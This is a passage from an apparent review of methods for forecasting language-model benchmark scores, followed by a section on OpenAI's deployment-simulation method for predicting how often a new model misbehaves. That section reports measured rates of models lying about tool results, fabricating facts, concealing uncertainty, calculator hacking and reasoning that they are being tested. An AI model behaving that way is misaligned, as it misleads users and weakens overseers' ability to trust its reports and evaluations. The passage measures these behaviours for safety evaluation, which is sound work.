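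Some of the error arises regardless of distance, because a model's score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, even at the end of training when the model is hardly changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a spread of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge over the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of these late scores divided by their average. To check that this measure, which takes little compute, was good enough, they trained 20 such models with different random seeds or different orders of the same text. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs.

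They then used the Bhagia ladder to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65, so noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. Noise also limits how accurate a forecast can be. If the large model's score moves by 2% between neighbouring checkpoints, a forecast within 0.5% was partly lucky.

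Developers often need only a ranking, for instance of 25 candidate training texts, and a noisy benchmark can still give the right order if the models' scores are far enough apart. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank the texts in the same order as large ones, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone.

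This suggests some easy fixes. Averaging scores over several checkpoints made forecasts more accurate. Dropping the noisier parts of a benchmark also helped, even when fewer than half the questions were left.

### Learning the curve from other training runs

All the methods so far assume a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast scores. It learned from 9,504 histories of how a score changed during training, taken from 144 published training runs with scores on 66 benchmarks each. NeuNeu predicts the scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual pieces of text.

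NeuNeu's average error over the 66 benchmarks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the advantage of knowing the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from training a network on past scores, and about 10% from using individual token probabilities. NeuNeu also worked for models much larger than those it was trained on, and for one with a different architecture.

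An error of 2 points is only modestly impressive, because many scores change little. On MMLU, guessing the average score from the training data missed by 3.9 points, and NeuNeu missed by 2.0. In Hu and colleagues' tests, NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve. Its ranges were also well calibrated, since those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

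Unlike a ladder, NeuNeu forecasts the end of a run from its beginning, so the developer has already paid for a fifth of the large model's training. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, not on tasks like GSM8K.

### Hinted scaling laws

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to get usable scores from models that are still on the floor. They make the benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. A model that solves almost nothing without help may solve a third of the problems with half a solution in front of it. They tried three ways of giving hints:

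- In truncation, the model sees the opening part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with a random selection of words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words are visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose every token. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the small model, so at a high H the teacher does most of the work.

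Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level in all three, and a larger hint acted much like a larger model. One formula could therefore cover both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-ten logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped curve. L is the bottom of the curve, not a loss, and A is the top. F is a floor that keeps the score flat until the curve rises above it. The three β constants set how much compute and hints help. To forecast scores on the original benchmark, the researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level and then set H to zero.

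A made-up example shows how the hints help. Let F and L be 0 and A be 1, and suppose masking gives these scores:

| Hint level | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0.75 | 50% | 78% |
| H = 0.5 | 12% | 32% |

The quantity inside σ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are 0 and 1.25 in the upper row, and −2 and −0.75 in the lower row, so ten times more compute adds 1.25 and an extra quarter of the solution adds 2. The model at 10^20 FLOP has log-odds of −0.75 when given half a solution. Removing that hint subtracts 2 × 2 = 4, which gives −4.75, or a score of 0.9%. Going from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP then adds 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, which gives −1, or a score of 27%. The small models' unhinted scores, about 0.2% and 0.9%, would have been based on one or two correct answers out of 256, while their hinted scores are based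 on dozens.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested logit mixing on GSM8K with the real Delphi models. Their formula, fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. The two-step method did no better when it was fitted only to the small Delphi models. It predicted a score near zero because its accuracy curve was fitted to the same flat scores.

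They also tested truncation and masking on Delphi and on four families of finished chat models, Google's Gemma-3 and three generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The benchmarks were GSM8K; AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Across all the families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted a score of almost 100% on AIME for a larger model that scores 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

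An ordinary curve is weakest in these cases. The main comparison leaves out families in which every model already scores above zero, and it compares the method with a simple curve that has two constants. The forecasts for the chat models average truncation and masking. On Delphi, those two methods missed by a lot in opposite directions beyond a tenfold extrapolation, so part of the accuracy there comes from errors cancelling. The researchers already had the large models' scores when they tested the method, and nobody has yet published a hinted forecast before training the model.

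The forecasts also used a substantial amount of data. For logit mixing, van Adrichem and colleagues sampled each small model at least 32 times on each of 256 problems at each of 29 hint levels, which comes to roughly 240,000 short answers per model. They also averaged the scores of three models, trained from different random seeds, at each compute budget below 10^23 FLOP. When they used only one model at each budget, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

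A hint can distinguish between models only if it leaves work that a more capable model does better. If the researchers gave the right answer 30% of the time, every model that otherwise scores near zero would score about 30%, whatever its ability. Truncation and masking therefore need a correct, readable solution that stops short of the answer. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had frontier models write solutions and then had a model remove the answers. They used only 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions, after excluding those with images, those with multiple-choice answers and those for which they couldn't generate a correct solution. These methods can't be used on problems that no person or model can solve yet, because there is no solution to draw hints from.

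Logit mixing needs a teacher that is better at the task than the student and splits text into the same tokens. For Delphi, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the solution was good enough. The chat families had no suitable outside teacher, so the researchers used a larger model from the same family, with worse results. In the Qwen2.5 family, small models sometimes outscored large ones at the same hint level because their token predictions were less confident, so the teacher's predictions determined the output more often.

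Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed to rank very weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that solve between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One attempt per problem with part of the solution shown recovered that order about as well as five attempts without hints. Masking was less reliable. On AIME it ranked the models no better than a single unaided attempt, because some model families gained more from the visible words than others.

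## How few test results reveal the rest of a model's scores?

Once a model exists, a developer can run the benchmarks instead of forecasting the scores from smaller models, but a full set of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Running a few and inferring the other scores would be cheaper, but this works only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

A model's scores on different tests largely rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers for about 97%. The first number is roughly a weighted average of all the scores, much like the capability indices that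 some forecasters plot over time. Within each model family, it rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, which suggests that scores move together because more compute makes a model better at nearly everything. The other two numbers mostly reflect how far a model leans towards reasoning or programming.

### A table of rank 2

A table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark has rank 2 if two numbers per model and two per benchmark are enough to reproduce every score. Each score is the product of the model's and benchmark's first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Every row is then a weighted sum of any two rows that aren't multiples of each other, so a few known scores can be enough to calculate the rest.

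In this made-up example, the log-odds are in brackets, and the new model has taken only two of the four tests:

| | Coding | Science | Mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) |
| Model B | 50% (0) | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | 50% (0) |
| New model | 73% (1) | 82% (1.5) | ? | ? |

Suppose the new model's row is p times A's row plus q times B's. The coding column gives 2p = 1, so p is 0.5. The science column gives p + q = 1.5, so q is 1. The new model's log-odds in mathematics are then 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which is a score of 88%. Its log-odds on puzzles are 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −0.5, which is a score of 38%.

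An error in a known score also causes errors in the forecasts. If the new model had scored 78% in science by bad luck, 4 points too low, the forecast for mathematics would have been off by 6 points, at 82%. Real scores contain such errors, so it helps to have more than the minimum of two.

### How BenchPress fills the gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used public scores to build BenchPress, which predicts the rest of a model's scores from a few test results. They started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight, which left a fuller table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

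BenchPress first converts percentages to log-odds (the "logit" transform), because a few points mean more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. It then rescales each benchmark to the same average and spread, and fits this formula:

predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The u numbers belong to the model and the v numbers to the benchmark. Each model therefore has three numbers, its offset and two u numbers. Finally, BenchPress converts the result back to a percentage.

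A procedure called alternating least squares finds the u and v numbers, starting from random values. It first holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and uses ordinary regression to find the two numbers for each model that best match that model's known scores. Then it holds the models' numbers fixed and does the same for the benchmarks. It repeats these two steps, with a small penalty on large values to avoid fitting the noise too closely. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

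To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On the August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. They also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of similar models and asked it to predict the missing ones. Its median error was 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 points when they showed them, perhaps because it had memorized some published results.

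The evidence that the right rank is low is stronger than the evidence that it is exactly 2. Rank 2 gave the lowest error on hidden scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos set aside the 17 newest models as a stricter test, rank 2 still did best on log-odds, but on raw percentages ranks 1 to 3 were too close to tell apart. Some of the apparent links between benchmarks come from very small samples. Scores on GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models in the table had scores for both.

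### What the best figures count

The median error of 3.93 points comes from revealing each model's scores on five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). A cheaper set of five gave a median error of 4.55 points.

Both figures are optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks by searching for those that worked best on this table. They warn that another table would need a new search. Advice on how to choose benchmarks can also prove unreliable. The revised version of *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) recommends a different method from the original and withdraws several statements that new runs contradicted.

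The median error of 3.93 also counts the revealed scores as predictions with no error. With five benchmarks and 84 models, up to 420 of the 2,604 errors were zero for this reason. If all 420 were zero, 3.93 is about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress had to predict.

The test on new models is closer to real use. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models that had come out earlier. They then revealed a random selection of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

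These figures also count each revealed score as an error of zero, which affects the last figure most. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, the reported median error of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 errors on the hidden scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 known scores, so the zeros matter much less. Its error was 7.0 points with five scores revealed and 5.7 with ten.

### Four points can decide a ranking

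An error of 4 or 5 points hardly matters when a developer is comparing a frontier model with a small one, but close competitors may differ by less than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked how often the predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark, using pairs in which at least one score was hidden:

| True gap between the models | Pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 589,830 | 83.8% |
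| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

In nearly a quarter of the pairs, the gap was less than 5 points. The percentages imply that BenchPress ordered only a little over half of these close pairs correctly, which is not much better than chance. This estimate is rough because the percentages are medians across benchmarks and can't be combined exactly. On a typical benchmark, BenchPress correctly identified 72.4% of the models in the top tenth.

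The range around each prediction is also wide. An interval meant to contain the true score 90% of the time spans about 27 points, so the interval around a forecast of 70% runs from about 56% to 84%.

Part of this error comes from the tests themselves. Rerunning a benchmark can change a model's score by 1 to 3 points, and switching testing software can change it by more than 5. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points.

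### A few questions from one benchmark

Developers can also save money by asking only some of a benchmark's questions. Suppose a model would answer 70% of a large benchmark's questions correctly. Its score on 50 random questions has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 200 questions.

Two well-known methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, try to do better with item response theory, a statistical method also used for human exams. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, give the basic formula:

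chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

θ is the model's ability, β sets how hard the question is, and α sets how strongly success depends on ability. Researchers estimate α and β for every question from the answers of earlier models. tinyBenchmarks then groups similar questions, asks the new model one from each group, estimates its θ and calculates its chance on every question it hasn't seen. metabench divides the range of ability into bands and picks the most informative question for each, which lets it keep only 3% of the questions in six benchmarks. But it needs results from many earlier models, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it tended to do poorly with about 30.

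Choosing the questions carefully may matter less than these methods suggest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per new model. Picking the questions at random and predicting the full score with a regression on earlier models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with taking the percentage correct. The more elaborate version of tinyBenchmarks cut it by 30%. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best one cut it by 42%, only five percentage points more than picking at random.

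Bowyer and colleagues later improved on random selection by choosing questions that track the total score closely but overlap little with each other. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random selection often works well but is unstable from one draw to the next.

### Predicting individual answers

Some methods predict a model's success on each question separately. One that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted from statistics, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), fits a regression for the new model from its 50 answers. The regression predicts whether the model will get a question right from which earlier models did. The predictions then help to correct the score on the 50 questions:

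estimate = score on asked questions + (share of questions not asked) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

Suppose a model gets 70% of 50 questions right in a benchmark of 1,000. The regression's predictions average 70% for those 50 questions but 64% for the other 950. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 70 + 0.95 × (64 − 70) = 64.3%. Even quite poor predictions for individual questions can improve the estimate of the total, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. So a method that estimates the total well may not accurately predict which questions the model will fail.

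These methods need earlier models to have answered the same questions, but public records often lack those answers. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models by the text of their answers to similar questions. On 18 tasks with 93 models, this method had an average error of 13.7 points with one answer per task, compared with 29.2 for the raw score on that one question. With eight answers, the raw score had the lower error, 9.2 points compared with 10.9, but combining methods reduced it to 7.3. Predicting a task's score with no answers from that task gave an average error of 10.4 points, almost the same as a BenchPress-style method on the same data. These errors are averages, so large misses affect them more than they affect Zeng and Papailiopoulos's medians.

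### Models stronger than any in the table

Developers most want to predict the scores of new models that may be better than all the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this case by fitting their methods to weaker models and predicting the scores of the strongest. Most methods were no better than the plain percentage correct on 50 random questions. AIPW kept an advantage, but it shrank as the gap between the new and old models grew.

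BenchPress has predicted the scores of some new top models more accurately. GPT-5 was one of the strongest models of its time, and BenchPress missed its scores by 14 points with one score revealed but by only 4.7 with five. Known scores can show that a model is generally stronger than its predecessors. Still, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of the models less accurately when they fitted BenchPress to the oldest third than when they fitted it to the middle third.

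They consider the method of Ruan and colleagues better suited to cases where the table has no model of similar strength. An observational scaling law uses the three capability numbers, S₁ to S₃, in place of training compute:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Because the numbers come from benchmark scores, one curve can cover many model families, including models whose training compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested them on 30 models that used more. On tasks where scores are known to jump suddenly, the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks from models that scored over 10 points lower. They published their formulas for future models in May 2024, and by September the forecasts had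 remained accurate for 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

To forecast scores on a new benchmark this way, a researcher needs to test only some of the older models on it. In one comparison, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. But the researcher still has to run the strong model on the standard tests that supply its capability numbers, so the method can't replace a forecast made before training. The method also needs a nearly complete table of scores. On BenchPress's sparse table, its median error was 5.9 points at best.

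In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the score that only 2% of finished models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of any one model. They used scores on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the ceiling is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

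They checked the ceilings by fitting them to one period's models and counting how many of the next period's models scored below them. On four benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The 2 points refer to the share of models below the ceiling, not to the error in predicting a model's score, and the check covered only models within the range of compute they had already seen. On the MATH problems, the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end.

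The study also found that about 20% of the evaluation budget was enough to recover nearly the same ceilings, and that 5% was enough on two of the benchmarks. The budget counts each model by its size and was reduced by testing fewer models, so the result doesn't mean that a new model can skip 80% of its tests.

### Unusual models and unreliable scores

A model can also be hard to predict because its strengths are unusual. *ProEval* (2026), which estimates scores from a few chosen questions, grouped models by their results on one benchmark and found three outliers. The other models' results poorly predicted how these three would score on a different test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the same weakness in BenchPress, whose error varies about 40-fold between models.

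The scores in the table may be misleading. About four in five come from AI developers' own publications, and a developer can choose the prompt, software and amount of reasoning that suit its model. BenchPress therefore predicts the score that would probably be published, which may be higher than the one an independent tester would get.

Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, is harder to allow for. An inflated score on one benchmark can raise the predictions for others. A leak also can't be detected from a predicted score alone, because the model hasn't taken the test, but a real score far above the prediction might be a sign of one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used this idea to check whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its questions than their scores on MATH-500, an older test, would suggest. Across 90 models they found a slight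 difference, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), and their analysis can't rule out a small effect.

### When to trust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for what made their own predictions more or less accurate. Their results suggest trusting a predicted score more when:

- many models have taken the benchmark, their scores aren't widely spread, and at least one other benchmark tracks it closely;
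- the model already has many known scores, and another model in the table has a very similar profile;
- the table includes models released shortly before this one.

Predictions were also better for reasoning models and for models with high scores. It made no clear difference whether the table included other models from the same company or other benchmarks on the same subject.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate each prediction's error from several of these signs and from how much different prediction methods disagreed. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions that the network rated most reliable, and 3.1 points for the top 60%. A developer could accept the predictions rated reliable and run the benchmarks for the rest. Newly published benchmarks will usually still need running, because few models have scores on them yet.

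## How many conversations are needed to forecast misbehaviour after release?

A few hundred problems can measure a model's ability in mathematics, because most models get many of them wrong. Misbehaviour in ordinary conversation is much rarer. When Williams and colleagues checked two weeks of ChatGPT traffic from March 2026, they found disallowed hateful content in about 39 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, and unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. At those rates, a few hundred conversations would probably contain neither.

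If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a sample of n conversations will contain np cases on average. When np is 3, the chance of at least one case is 95%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies this to a sample of 100,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%, or 3 per 100,000, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that sample.

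One case is enough to prove that the behaviour exists, but not to estimate precisely how common it is. If it occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. More cases make the estimate more precise, because its standard error is roughly the rate divided by √k, where k is the number of cases. With 100 cases, the standard error is 10% of the rate, so 95% of estimates fall within about 20% of the true rate. Eight cases are usually enough to estimate the rate within a factor of two.

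| True rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | For an estimate within a factor of two | For an estimate within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per 100,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 1 million |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 per 100,000 | 3 million | 8 million | 100 million |

Checking a forecast adds a second sampling error, because the developer also has to estimate the real rate from a sample. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI combines the two numbers of cases into one effective number:

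k = 1 / (1/k_forecast + 1/k_real)

With 20 cases in each sample, k is 10, and even a perfect forecasting method would appear to be off by more than 1.7× in one comparison out of ten. With 100 cases in each, that figure falls to 1.3×.

All of this assumes a random sample of the conversations the model will have after release. No developer has such a sample before release, so the forecast has to use a substitute.

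### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's substitute is the conversations that users had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's recent traffic. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, keeping everything before it. This opening part is the prefix.
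2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze it. Another model applies these instructions to the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same frozen instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

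The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses how a user might react differently to a new model and change the course of the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but the estimates didn't improve much.

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 supplied about 200,000 each. The other 700,000 or so, more than half of the total, came from GPT-5.4 and were used to check the last set of forecasts, not to make them. The sample left out business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's developer interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts may be less accurate for the users and conversations it left out.

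Eleven of the 20 tracked behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and encouraging delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to keep working in the background.

Keeping the grading instructions fixed matters because a change in measurement can look like a change in the model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies. Three months later, OpenAI forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when it compared the two models directly, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the sixfold drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

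### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for three releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest errors were about ten times the median. Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and produced the other two sets afterwards to test the method.

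These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
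| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who saw that forecast could have tried to fix the problem before release.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of past conversations that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

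Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where its prompts produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's lead is much narrower when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

Prompts chosen for their difficulty are poorly suited to predicting rates. To convert a score on them into a real-world rate, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour through the results of three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

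### Copying the previous model's rates did about as well

A developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that their method would beat this simple rule. The prediction failed, because although their method was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

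The rates in the paper show that the simulation's median error for GPT-5.4 alone was about 1.5×. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 gave about the same median error, because many behaviours hardly changed between the two models.

The score in the registered test measures how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right, and common behaviours can affect it a lot. Fabricated facts worsened the simulation's average score the most, and the simulation would have had the better average if that behaviour were excluded. But most of its advantage on the other behaviours came from lying about tools. With only 20 behaviours and such uneven weights, the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

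Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It beat the old rates on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and on three of the other nine. But this split favours the simulation, because it selects the cases where the old rates turned out to be wrong. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

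Only the first of the team's two sets of forecasts was made entirely before release. The team registered it on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set had no significant advantage over either the old rates or Challenging Prompts. The second set clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006) until the team corrected an error in the comparison, which weakened the result to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this final figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

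They also found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple rule look worse than it was. Without the public registration and the published corrections, outsiders would have had a much more favourable view of the method.

### Why more conversations wouldn't have fixed the worst errors

The forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was about 21 times higher, at 35.2. About 200,000 conversations were available from GPT-5.2. A sample of that size should contain about three cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real rate, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Chance also can't plausibly explain why the forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, because that forecast would have been based on about 250 cases, enough for a sampling error of only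 about 12%.

The cause must therefore be a difference between the simulated conversations and the real ones. Either the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works, or users were asking for different things by the time the new model came out. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This replay uses the right model and the right user messages, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulation. They measured the effect of changed messages by comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

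The two errors multiply. Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 30 per 100,000, but replaying the model's own conversations gives 10 and replaying older conversations gives 8. The simulation lowers the estimate by a factor of 3 and the older messages lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is 3.75 times too low. If the older conversations had given 20 instead, the errors would have partly cancelled, leaving the forecast only 1.5 times too low.

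The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users. They have since changed this. Calculator hacking also involves a browser tool, and a tool that responds differently in a simulation can change what the model does next.

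Later results suggest the simulation has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations in July 2026, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, and most of that could have been sampling noise. For dishonesty and similar behaviours, the median error was 1.5×, and several of the errors were too large to be noise. These figures measure only how realistic the simulation is, so a full forecast could have a larger error.

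OpenAI also stopped comparing a simulated new model with the real old one. It now simulates both on the same conversations and reports the difference. If the simulation makes both models appear 30% too well behaved, the ratio between them is still right. Using this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI called a difference significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust this threshold for the number of behaviours it tested, so one or two of the reported changes may be false alarms.

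There is still little evidence on how well the improved method forecasts real rates. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release and warned that they were experimental and sometimes had significant biases. It then changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. GPT-5.4 is the only one of these releases with a published comparison between blinded forecasts and real outcomes.

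Changes in what users ask also limit these forecasts. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week during one model's release than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not be responsible for all of the variation. The team had sampled from long periods to get a broad mix of conversations, but now thinks the most recent ones might have been better. Using only recent conversations would match what users ask after release more closely, but would leave a developer with fewer to draw from.

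### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Steps 3 and 5 look for problems that nobody has named yet. Williams and colleagues are aware of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in this ChatGPT traffic, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their automated search found it in a simulation of that release. However, this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it when they ran the search.

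For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the prediction that no new misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate, and calculated the lowest rate they could rule out using 700,000 conversations. They assumed they would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. To meet that limit, a behaviour must be common enough that about 20 cases are expected in the sample, which is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

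The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, so the prediction held. But the assumption that ten cases are enough to be noticed is untested. For a simulation with 200,000 conversations to give the same assurance, a misbehaviour would have to occur at a rate of about 10 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures require other methods.

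### What outsiders can do with public conversations

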